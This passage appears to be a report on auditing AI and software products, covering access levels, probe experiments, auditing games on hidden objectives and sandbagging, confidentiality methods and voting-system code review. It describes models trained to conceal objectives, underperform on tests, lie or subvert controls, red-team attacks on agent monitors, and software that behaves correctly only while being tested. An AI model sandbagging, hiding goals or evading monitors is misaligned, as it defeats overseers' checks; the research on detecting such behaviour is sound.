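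Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a middle position. They want every audit to have at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself, the queries are easy to repeat, and the method works whatever is inside the system. They also hold that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong, because it assumes that the company passes on the system's real answers and that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

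Companies resist deeper access for several reasons. Goyal and colleagues list concerns about trade secrets and about exposing personal or sensitive information. A leaked model is also easy to copy, and Casper and colleagues accept that a leak could harm the public as well as the developer if criminals used the model. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its AI Act, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than access to source code. It gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

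Black-box access has risks too. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used it to work out details of a model's design, recover parts of its training data or train a cheaper imitation on its answers. The companies' case against deeper access therefore has to rest on the additional risk, which depends on how they provide that access. Companies already take such risks when it suits them. Brundage and colleagues note that they show confidential material to financial auditors, penetration testers and potential buyers of the business.

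### Trading access for data and computing

Auditors need more than access. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments that varied three resources together: how far the auditor could see into a model, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power the analysis used. The auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task. The researchers measured its computing power by its number of parameters, or adjustable values. They ran each combination of resources 64 times.

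| Task | Models audited | Queries | Size of probe (parameters) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Average error of the estimate |
| Detect answers that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | AUROC |
| Detect lies | 4 language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | AUROC |

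A classifier sorts cases into groups, such as applicants to accept or reject. AUROC measures how well a detector separates two kinds of case. For a probe that detects lies, it is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The first task was to estimate the fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model accepts 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Seeing inside the model reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. These results make sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to calculate two averages.

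In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query about one case with the model's answer to another, choosing a similar case that the model had judged with similar confidence. Probes that saw only the final yes or no did no better than chance, however many queries they had. On average, access to the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference, and a larger probe rarely helped. When the researchers stopped matching confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect the swaps almost perfectly.

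The third task used true-or-false questions that a language model had answered either honestly or under an instruction to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. The hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of conversations from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without any hidden layer and about 0.06 with one. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

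The paper presents its results as level curves, which join combinations of resources that work equally well. On Mistral, with the largest probe, an auditor with 100 conversations and one hidden layer reached an average AUROC of 0.849. An auditor with 1,000 conversations, but only the text and the word probabilities, reached 0.856. Both points lie close to the level curve for 0.85, so ten times as much data made up for the missing layer. The ratio was larger at higher scores. Matching 180 conversations with the layer (0.884) took 3,000 without it (0.883), about 17 times as many. On Llama, more data did not make up for the missing layer within the range tested, because 3,000 conversations without hidden layers (0.915) still did worse than 100 with one (0.936).

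The researchers had trained these probes on labelled examples of the same kind of lie they were tested on. On other kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and full access. On one kind, in which the model picked an option it didn't normally choose, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than guessing. More training data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes had learned to recognize traces of the instruction to lie. Auditors will seldom have thousands of labelled examples of the right kind of lie, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic figure.

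The experiments have other limits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, trained on artificial data. The language models were full-sized, but the researchers tested them for only one kind of fault, on benchmark data. Unlike a human auditor, a probe can't change its plan after an odd result. Better methods might also achieve more with the same resources. The study did not test access to weights, training data or documents. The results are good evidence that the access auditors need depends on the question, but the exchange rates may not apply to other products.

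### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential example. The researchers gave a model a hidden objective connected with reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers, and trained the model to conceal it. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it requests failed.

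The result only weakly supports Casper and colleagues. There was one black-box team, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful team they describe had both the weights and the training data, so its success doesn't show which of the two an auditor should ask for.

Auditors did much worse, even with deep access, in a game that Taylor, Black and colleagues ran in late 2025 and described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Three or four auditors received five models, two of which had learned to underperform, and had to say which were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. In the first phase, they spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception in the activations. They classified one model correctly. They wrongly suspected all three honest models, and the only model they judged fit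 for release was sandbagging. Relying on the probes would have improved their verdicts somewhat, but the auditors did not trust them enough to do so.

In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They caught the sandbagger they had previously recommended for release and cleared one honest model, but lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger. Their final score was two out of five, slightly worse than chance. Fine-tuning worked better than this score suggests. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models on that test. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The auditors also ran out of time to fine-tune every model on every test, and later analysis suggested that with more time they would probably have caught the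 second sandbagger.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure what a model can do. An auditor can then assess how dangerous the model could be without knowing whether it was hiding its abilities. However, the opposing team had deliberately trained these models to underperform, and the corrective training might work less well on a model that started sandbagging on its own.

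Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. They prepared 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations, and trained them not to confess. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

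With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with tougher training against confession. One such tool, meant to make a model more honest, often led models to admit to faults they did not have, which wasted the agent's time.

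One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that used activations helped to find it. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, using varied prompts from the second AI model, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the four versions. A series of ordinary tests could have missed it, which is a problem for mathbabe's view that consistent passes are enough.

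Internal access may still be useful despite these results. A more capable agent or an experienced human might make better use of the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. An auditor who finds nothing with these methods has therefore learned fairly little.

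### Matching access to the question

The experiments support Casper and colleagues on swapped answers and hidden abilities, where black-box auditors performed at or below chance, and mathbabe on differences between groups. The companies are partly right, since auditors could often do without most of a model's internals. But even the best black-box tool in *AuditBench* needed to bypass the chat format, which a customer of a finished product usually can't do, so auditors should at least be able to query the model directly, without the surrounding product. None of the experiments measured how often audits lead to leaks, so they can't show how much risk deeper access adds.

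A company can also let auditors fine-tune a model or read its activations without giving them a copy, so the minimum access listed in the table below does not always mean having the weights. Answers listed without a study follow from what each kind of access allows.

| Question | Least access that can answer it | Reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product give harmful answers to a known kind of request? | Black-box, on the version customers will use | The answer is the evidence, though a clean result covers only the cases tried |
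| Does it treat two groups differently on average? | Black-box, with enough queries | Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 in the tests by Goyal and colleagues |
| Did it harm people in a trial or an earlier version? | Records of real use | mathbabe uses historical data to see how systems treated actual people |
| Does the model have a hidden habit that nobody has described? | Black-box, with direct access to the model outside its chat format | The best tool found 58.0% in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, so a failure to find anything proves little |
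| Did the model refuse a request, or did a filter block it? | Grey-box, with the filter switched off | From outside, both look the same |
| Has the company swapped the model's answers? | Grey-box, with raw scores and preferably hidden layers | Final answers alone were no better than chance for Goyal and colleagues |
| Is the model telling a kind of lie for which labelled examples exist? | Grey-box, with word probabilities and a lot of data for some models, or one hidden layer for others | Goyal and colleagues found that the trade worked on Mistral but not on Llama |
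| Could the model do something dangerous that it does not do in tests? | Fine-tuning | One correct example restored the hidden abilities in the game by Taylor and colleagues |
| Does ordinary code contain a master password or other back door? | White-box, with the source code | Guessing the trigger could take thousands of years |
| Did test questions or illegal material get into the training data? | The training data | The model's answers may give no sign of it |
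| Did managers know about a fault and release the product anyway? | Incident files, records of decisions and interviews | The product contains no record of who knew what |

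## Protecting trade secrets during an audit

To answer many of their questions, auditors need material that a company would never publish, such as source code or training data. The company has to let auditors use this material while keeping it confidential. The methods range from nondisclosure agreements to cryptography that lets an auditor check a fact without seeing the data behind it. Stronger protection usually costs more money and takes more time, and it often limits what the auditor can examine.

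### What can leak, and to whom

A thief can carry a product's entire source code away on a memory stick, and an expert who has read it for a week can remember the main ideas without copying anything. Nobody could memorise a model's weights, but a copy of the file works as well as the original. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 200 gigabytes, so a company can slow a thief down somewhat by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold it.

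Training methods are harder to protect, because one sentence about which data or settings worked might save a competitor months. Anthropic considers computing and training information commercially sensitive. A leak of customer data mainly hurts the customers, and privacy law may forbid the company from showing auditors data with names attached. Unreleased plans can leak through trivial details. For example, anyone who learns that an audit firm has booked three weeks in March for a company's new product knows that the product exists and roughly when it will go on sale.

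Competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services would like most of this material. The auditor's other clients are a less obvious risk. METR, for example, works with several rival AI developers, and a researcher who means no harm could still let one developer's methods shape the questions they ask the next.

Thieves may also find the auditor easier to break into than the company. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave METR's programs access to publicly available models, and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody got sensitive information in either incident, but it counted both as near misses and spent more on security.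 The lack of similar reports from other auditors is not evidence that they are safer. A company should check an auditor's security before sending anything, and should keep its most valuable material on its own machines where it can.

### Confidentiality agreements

A contract is the cheapest protection. In it, the company lists the information covered, what the auditors may use it for, and when they must return or destroy it. The contract names the individuals who may see the code, rather than giving access to the whole audit firm. Each of them signs it, and the company can object to anyone who, for instance, advises a competitor. The contract should also list what it still allows, such as reporting a crime or answering a regulator's questions.

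Lawyers can often draft a nondisclosure agreement in days, but it protects secrets only by deterring leaks. After a leak, a court can award damages but can't make a competitor forget what it learned, and the company may never find out who leaked the information. If the agreement is too broad, a cautious auditor may keep quiet about a real danger.

People also reveal secrets by accident, which a signed agreement does little to prevent. METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy in its account of how it handles confidential information. At the strictest level, only the researchers who work on an unreleased model know about it. They refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and call its developer "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company they mean. Only they can see the model's output, and they use a private copy of METR's analysis code.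 New staff practise on mock questions. METR warns staff about meeting titles on screens outside rooms, thin walls, and bets on prediction markets. They are also told not to confirm that METR does *not* have access to something. If they readily deny having access when METR lacks it, their silence at other times implies that METR has it.

METR backs these habits with technical controls. Staff log in with authentication methods that resist phishing and, for most services, only from approved devices. METR uses software to monitor its logs for signs of theft. It tests and audits its security at least once a year, and outside experts advise it on weaknesses. These measures helped METR obtain a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an accountant judges whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II examination also tests whether the controls worked over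 a period of months, so a company can learn more about an auditor from it. METR published its account of these measures in February, a month before the theft of its key.

### Review rooms

A company that doesn't want its code on the auditors' computers can have them inspect it on a computer the company provides. Lawyers have long done this in American patent cases, where a company may have to show its source code to experts working for a competitor. The model protective order of the federal court for Northern California sets out a typical arrangement. The owner puts a searchable copy of the code in a secured room, on a secured computer that isn't connected to the internet or any other machine. The experts may not copy it to any device. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure that they don't record or transmit the code. The experts can ask for paper copies of the limited passages they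 need, and must keep a log of who reads the copies. People who have seen the most sensitive technical material may not help write patents in the same field until two years after the case ends.

Work in the owner's review room is slow because the experts have to travel, keep office hours and use the tools that the owner agrees to install. The room prevents bulk copying, but the experts can still remember what they see. Their own work is also stored on a machine that the other side controls, which caused a problem for the *New York Times* in its copyright suit against OpenAI. OpenAI let the plaintiffs search its training data on two dedicated virtual machines. In November 2024, after the plaintiffs had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased results stored on one of the machines. The newspaper's lawyers told the court that they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate,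 but that their team would have to redo a week's work. OpenAI blamed a system change that the plaintiffs had requested.

Auditors should agree on the tools with the company and try out the room where they will work before the audit period begins. They also need somewhere to keep notes and results that the company can neither read nor erase. The company may want to check the notes for secrets before the notes leave the building, which is reasonable if it has a deadline for doing so. When the product is an AI model, auditors also need a lot of computing power in the room. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach depended on OpenAI for their computing power.

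### Britain's Huawei centre

In 2010 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened a permanent centre for this kind of review, the Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. It did so under an agreement with the British government, which feared that China might use Huawei's equipment to spy on or disrupt British networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, but they had high-level British security clearance. They could read the source code of Huawei products used in those networks, and they shared their findings with the government and the phone companies.

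In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted government employees to do the work. A government review kept the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll, partly because this gave them better access to the company's code and engineers. Instead, the government set up an oversight board in 2014. A senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy and other members from government and the telecoms industry. Each year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters and raised no major concerns.

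The board's first reports were reassuring, but in 2018 it said it could give only "limited assurance" that the centre's work had dealt with the risks to national security. One of the main reasons was that the centre could not show that the source code it read was the code in the equipment. A reviewer can normally check this by compiling the source code and comparing the result with the program on sale. This comparison did not work for Huawei's software because the build process was too complicated and irregular, so a clean review of the code proved little about the equipment in British telephone exchanges.

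The 2019 report also described poor workmanship. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, the reviewers found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and 304 partial copies of 14 versions. Engineers who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily leave it in the others. The board saw no material progress on the problems it had reported the year before. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state. In 2020 the board reported that the reviewers had found more flaws, and more serious ones, than the year before. The board considered one of them, in broadband equipment, nationally significant.

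The reviewers could find faults, but they couldn't show that they had found most of them or that a repair would reach every product, and more access to the code would not have changed that. In July 2020 the British government told phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions had cut the company off from chips it relied on, and British officials did not think they could vouch for equipment redesigned around other chips.

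Because Huawei opened its code to review at a centre in Britain, the public could read years of reports on its engineering flaws. Ericsson and Nokia had no comparable centre there, so the reports can't show whether their code was any better. A company considering a similar arrangement should expect the same disadvantage unless its competitors have to undergo similar reviews.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

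An embedded evaluator is an outside auditor who works inside the company with almost as much access as an employee. The company supplies a laptop and accounts on its internal systems, so its secrets stay on its own machines, as they do in a review room. But the evaluator can follow a lead from a chat message to a test result and then to the person who ran the test, without asking the company for each record.

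METR's team at Anthropic works on these terms, which Anthropic has compared to those of resident bank examiners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* adds that Anthropic decides which information falls within the categories it can have redacted. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with money.

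According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They had been there for two months when Anthropic announced the arrangement in October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The assessment took about 28 person-weeks for one broad question about one company, not counting Anthropic's staff time.

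Shorter audits can be productive too. In March a METR employee published the results of a three-week exercise attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises uncovered several new vulnerabilities. An audit like this creates a new secret to protect, because a list of ways to get past a monitor could be as useful to an attacker as the source code.

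Embedded evaluators still know what they learned after they leave the office, and the company can do little about this except choose them carefully and restrict what they work on next. Working closely with the staff may also make evaluators less independent.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, dispute resolution, cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. The assessors may consult internal models, source code and training data, according to 钛媒体's Chinese news brief *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*.

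Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. The team will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

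On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But he thinks the company seems to be retreating from Altman's promise, and hopes the pilot will be a step towards keeping it.

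On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. The public knows about this because OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

There is a reasonable case for limiting auditors' access, since an auditor studying one question doesn't need to see all of a company's secrets, and each additional reader adds some risk. But the company then has to guess in advance which records will matter, and outsiders can't tell a bad guess from an attempt to hide something. The limits would be easier to defend if auditors could quickly request more access and a neutral person settled disagreements.

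### Secure enclaves

All these methods require the company to trust a person with its secrets. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without revealing its data to anyone, including whoever operates the machine. It is useful when both sides have something to hide. Suppose the auditors of the pharmacy chain's assistant have 1,000 test conversations about dangerous combinations of medicines. They don't want the model's developer to see the questions, and the developer doesn't want them to have the weights. For a test of the model alone, they could proceed as follows:

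1. The two sides write a short test program together. Both read it, and both calculate its hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. A machine loads the program into an enclave. The chip calculates the hash itself and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is an attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature and the hash. The developer then sends the weights and the auditors send the questions, encrypted so that only the program inside the enclave can read them.
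4. The program puts the questions to the model, grades the answers by the agreed rules and releases one signed line: 987 of 1,000 correct. It then erases everything else.

| | Developer sees it | Auditors see it | Machine's operator sees it | Public sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Test questions | No | Yes | No | No |
| Model's answers | No | No | No | No |
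| Test program | Yes | Yes | Possibly | If both sides agree |
| Score | Yes | Yes | If both sides agree | If both sides agree |

The model fails with a score of 987 out of 1,000, because the chain's scope required 990. But nobody knows which 13 answers were wrong, or whether any of them could have killed someone. The program could release the failed conversations to the auditors, though a longer output would also let a malicious program leak more of the weights. A score between 0 and 1,000 carries at most about ten bits of information, while the weights of a model with eight billion parameters take up 128 billion bits at two bytes each. An enclave therefore works much better for a fixed test than for an open-ended search for problems.

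Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype of this kind for *Attestable Audits* (2025) and ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried a similar set-up with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, using a public model and public test data in place of real secrets. AVERI's trial with Google in August 2026 used confidential questions, though on a small model and with some reliance on Google's own services. The specialist work of writing the test program and checking all the software that runs with it is a bigger obstacle than speed. Phala, which sells confidential computing, found in 2024 that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

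The hardware is also weaker than its makers' descriptions might suggest. In autumn 2025, three groups of researchers published attacks that use a small device placed between a computer's memory and its processor. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, defeated protections on Intel and AMD chips with about $50 worth of parts. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an Intel chip's attestation key with equipment that cost less than $1,000. TEE.fail extended this approach to newer memory and to AMD chips, and could also fake the attestations that Nvidia's protected mode relies on. Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products resist physical attacks of this sort.

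All three attacks require physical access to the machine, so its location matters a great deal in an audit. A developer that hosts the enclave could read the questions, or forge the attestation and invent a score. Auditors who host it could steal the weights. It is safer to seal the machine and keep it on camera in a data centre that neither side controls, though both sides then have to trust the data centre's operators.

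### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it doesn't require anyone to trust a chip. Suppose the pharmacy chain scores customers to decide which ones a pharmacist should phone. A customer gets 2 points for each risky pair of medicines and 1 point for each decade of age over 60, and a pharmacist phones everyone with 7 points or more. The chain keeps the 2 and the 1 secret, and the auditors want to check a customer's score without learning them.

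All the arithmetic below uses remainders after division by 23.

1. The chain commits itself to its numbers. It picks a random number to go with each one and publishes the remainder of 2 to the power of the secret number times 3 to the power of the random one. For the secret 2 and the random number 3, that is 2² × 3³ = 108, which leaves 16. For the secret 1 and the random number 2, it is 2¹ × 3² = 18. The chain publishes 16 and 18.
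2. The auditors choose a test patient, who is 80 and has three risky pairs of medicines.
3. The chain replies with the score, 3×2 + 2×1 = 8, and with the random numbers combined in the same way, 3×3 + 2×2 = 13.
4. The auditors calculate 16³ × 18² from the published numbers and 2⁸ × 3¹³ from the reply. Both leave 4, so the score is consistent with the numbers the chain committed to.

The check works because 16³ × 18² has the same remainder as (2² × 3³)³ × (2¹ × 3²)², which multiplies out to 2⁸ × 3¹³. The published 16 does not reveal the secret, because 2⁵ × 3⁴ also leaves a remainder of 16, so the secret could be 5. With numbers this small, the chain could also cheat by later claiming that the secret was 5. Real systems use numbers so large that finding a second match should be infeasible. They still depend on unproven assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and an advance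 in mathematics could break them.

The auditors have learned one score, which already reveals something about the two secrets. If they also asked for the score of a patient aged 100 with one risky pair, they would get 6 and could solve the two equations for both secrets. A more elaborate proof would show only that a score was at least 7.

A proof of a language model's computation must cover billions of multiplications for each token, or fragment of a word, plus other steps that are harder to prove. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, produced in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 passes would take more than ten days on the same equipment. zkPyTorch, a tool published by the company Polyhedra in 2025, took about 150 seconds per token for a Llama 3 model on a single processor core, so a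 300-token reply would take twelve and a half hours. More machines can share the work, but they cost money, and the largest models are many times bigger than these.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) also describes a way to prove facts about how a developer trained a model. An auditor could use it to check, for example, whether the training data contained a copyrighted work, without seeing the rest of the data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated the method on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than leading language models.

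A proof confirms only the calculation that the auditors asked about, so they can't use it to discover anything unexpected. They also need a separate check that the chain phones customers according to the rule it committed to. For a small fixed rule like this one, a proof needs few resources and protects the secret well. For the 1,000 conversations about medicines, an enclave would need fewer resources, according to published figures, and is the better choice if the two sides can agree on who looks after the machine.

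## Examining the code

Auditors who get a product's source code rarely have time to read all of it. Blaze, Cordero and colleagues estimate in *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (2007) that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour under the best conditions. At that rate, the system's more than 800,000 lines would have taken the team's eight reviewers about 1,000 hours each, but they had the code for only six weeks. Auditors therefore look for the places where a fault would do the most damage, read those closely, and use software to search the rest.

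The Sequoia team was part of California's Top-to-Bottom Review, for which Debra Bowen, then Secretary of State, asked the University of California to examine voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. According to UCSB Computer Science, 43 of the state's 58 counties used these systems. They were already in service, so this was not an audit before release, but the code reviewers' work would have been much the same. Each system had a source-code team, a red team and a document team, and another group checked whether voters with disabilities could use the machines. Blaze (2007), in *California voting systems code review now released*, counts 42 researchers in all.

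### A copy that builds, and a map of it

Auditors should first compile the product themselves, using the company's source code, build instructions and outside libraries. If it won't compile, something is missing. Several later steps also require auditors to change the program and run it again.

The Sequoia reviewers started on May 31, 2007, received the code on June 7 and never got a full build environment. They could not recompile the system to experiment with it, or check that its source code matched the machines in use. The red team had the machines but couldn't build the software either. *Are Your Votes Really Counted?* (Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues, 2008) reports that, to pause a voting machine's program and look at its memory, the red team had to copy a small debugging program into an unused part of the machine's memory chip and redirect the original program to it by hand. With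 a working build, they could have compiled the debugging program in.

Auditors next map what the program exchanges data with. Balzarotti and colleagues listed every port and card slot, the data that passed through each, and how the receiving machine checked it. In the Sequoia system, a computer at the election office wrote the ballot onto memory cartridges, which poll workers put into touchscreen machines. The same cartridges carried the votes back to the office. Because the data moved in a loop, one corrupted machine might be able to corrupt the others.

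A map of the pharmacy chain's app would show the prescription records, the refill system, customers' accounts and every outside server the app contacts. The auditors would mark each point where data from someone with little authority, such as a customer or temporary clerk, reaches a part of the system that has more authority. Those points are usually the best places to start reading the code.

### Reading the riskiest parts

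Blaze and colleagues tested the claim that the system was secure against tampering. Once they had strong evidence that one part was open to a certain kind of tampering, they moved on, because they saw little point in finding thirty ways to do something an attacker could already do in three ways. This was a sensible use of six weeks, but a company can't treat the resulting list of faults as a complete list of what to repair.

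The faults were often elementary. In one example from Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, Diebold's software reserved memory for a single character and then wrote the full name and location of a file into it. The extra characters overwrote whatever was stored next to that space. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who controls the text can sometimes use it to run their own instructions on the computer. One of Diebold's passwords was "diebold", and Sequoia had invented its own password encryption, which added three fixed letters to the end of the password.

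Reviewers also look for code that should not be in the product. The federal voting standards prohibited most interpreters, which are programs that carry out new commands while the machine is running. The UC Santa Barbara Computer Security Group's *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System* reports that the red team found a working interpreter in Sequoia's certified touchscreen machine. One of the interpreter's commands could reset a counter that Sequoia's representatives had described as tamper-proof.

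A skilled programmer can hide a back door by making it look like an ordinary mistake or by scattering it across several files. Blaze and colleagues warn that a review like theirs is particularly unlikely to find one. Even for unintentional mistakes, they think a manual review that found half would be doing very well by industry standards.

### Automated analysis and fuzzing

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. A simple tool flags every place where a program copies text without checking its length. A better one follows data through the program, and could list every route a customer's message could take to the pharmacy's refill system without passing the prescription check. Blaze and colleagues used a commercial tool called Fortify on parts of the Sequoia code. They found such tools helpful, but limited by many false alarms, coverage of only a few of the error types that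 matter for security, and a lack of support for some of the system's programming languages. The reviewers still did most of the work by hand.

Fuzzing runs the program on large numbers of malformed inputs and checks for failures. Suppose the refill program accepts a file only if it begins with a particular four-byte code. Random bytes would match about once in 4.3 billion (256⁴) attempts, so almost no tests would get past the first check. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input reaches. If the program checks the code one byte at a time, the fuzzer can detect when the first byte is right, keep it and vary the second. Trying each value in turn takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts. Auditors normally add instructions to record this information when they compile the program, which is another reason to insist on a copy that builds.

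The California red team built a tool to write invalid or unusual data to memory cards. One malformed cartridge made the touchscreen machine create a folder where a critical system file should have been, after which the machine could not load a ballot.

A fuzzer can detect a crash more easily than a wrong dose, so the pharmacy's auditors would have to add a check that stops the program whenever an order differs from the prescription in drug, strength or quantity. The fuzzer can then search for inputs that trigger it.

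### Components from other suppliers

Most commercial programs contain a lot of code from outside the company. Auditors need a list, often called a software bill of materials, of every outside component and its version. They compare it with public databases of known faults, then check whether the product uses the faulty part. An old library with a flaw in its image reader matters much less in a program that never opens images. When Balzarotti and colleagues examined another manufacturer's system in Ohio later in 2007, its election office software came with a version of Java that had a known flaw of exactly this kind.

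The company's list of components may be incomplete, so auditors should also search the compiled product for components the list omits. The Huawei reviewers found dozens of copies of one library, which shows how much a product can differ from a simple list.

Databases of known faults can't reveal a new attack on a supplier. In March 2024, an engineer investigating slow logins found a back door in XZ Utils, a free compression tool used in many Linux systems. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release but not in the public source repository, where reviewers would normally look. So auditors should compare the packages a company uses with their published source, at least for components that handle logins, updates or secrets.

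### Demonstrating a fault

A suspicious line of code may be harmless because another part of the program blocks the attack. To find out, auditors try the attack on a test copy with invented data and go no further than they need to. For the pharmacy, one unauthorised refill for an imaginary patient would be enough to show that the attack works.

The Sequoia red team worked in a secure room on machines that no county was using. It put a malicious program on a USB stick, and the election office computer ran the program automatically when someone inserted the stick. The program altered cartridges as the computer wrote them, and the cartridges replaced the software on the touchscreen machines. The new software detected when officials were running their pre-election accuracy test and counted correctly until the test was over. Officials could not have learned from any single fault on the list that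 one USB stick could do all this.

A demonstration also helps show what would happen after an attack. Blaze and colleagues graded attacks by whether anyone would notice them and whether officials could recover the true result. The table gives four of their examples.

| What the attacker can reach | What the attacker could do | Would ordinary election reports reveal it? | Could a hand recount recover the votes? |
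|---|---|---|---|
| The election office network | Steal database passwords and change any election data | No | No |
| One voter's card | Vote several times | Yes | No |
| One results cartridge | Change the votes stored on it | No | Yes |
| One results cartridge | Add votes to other precincts | Yes | Yes |

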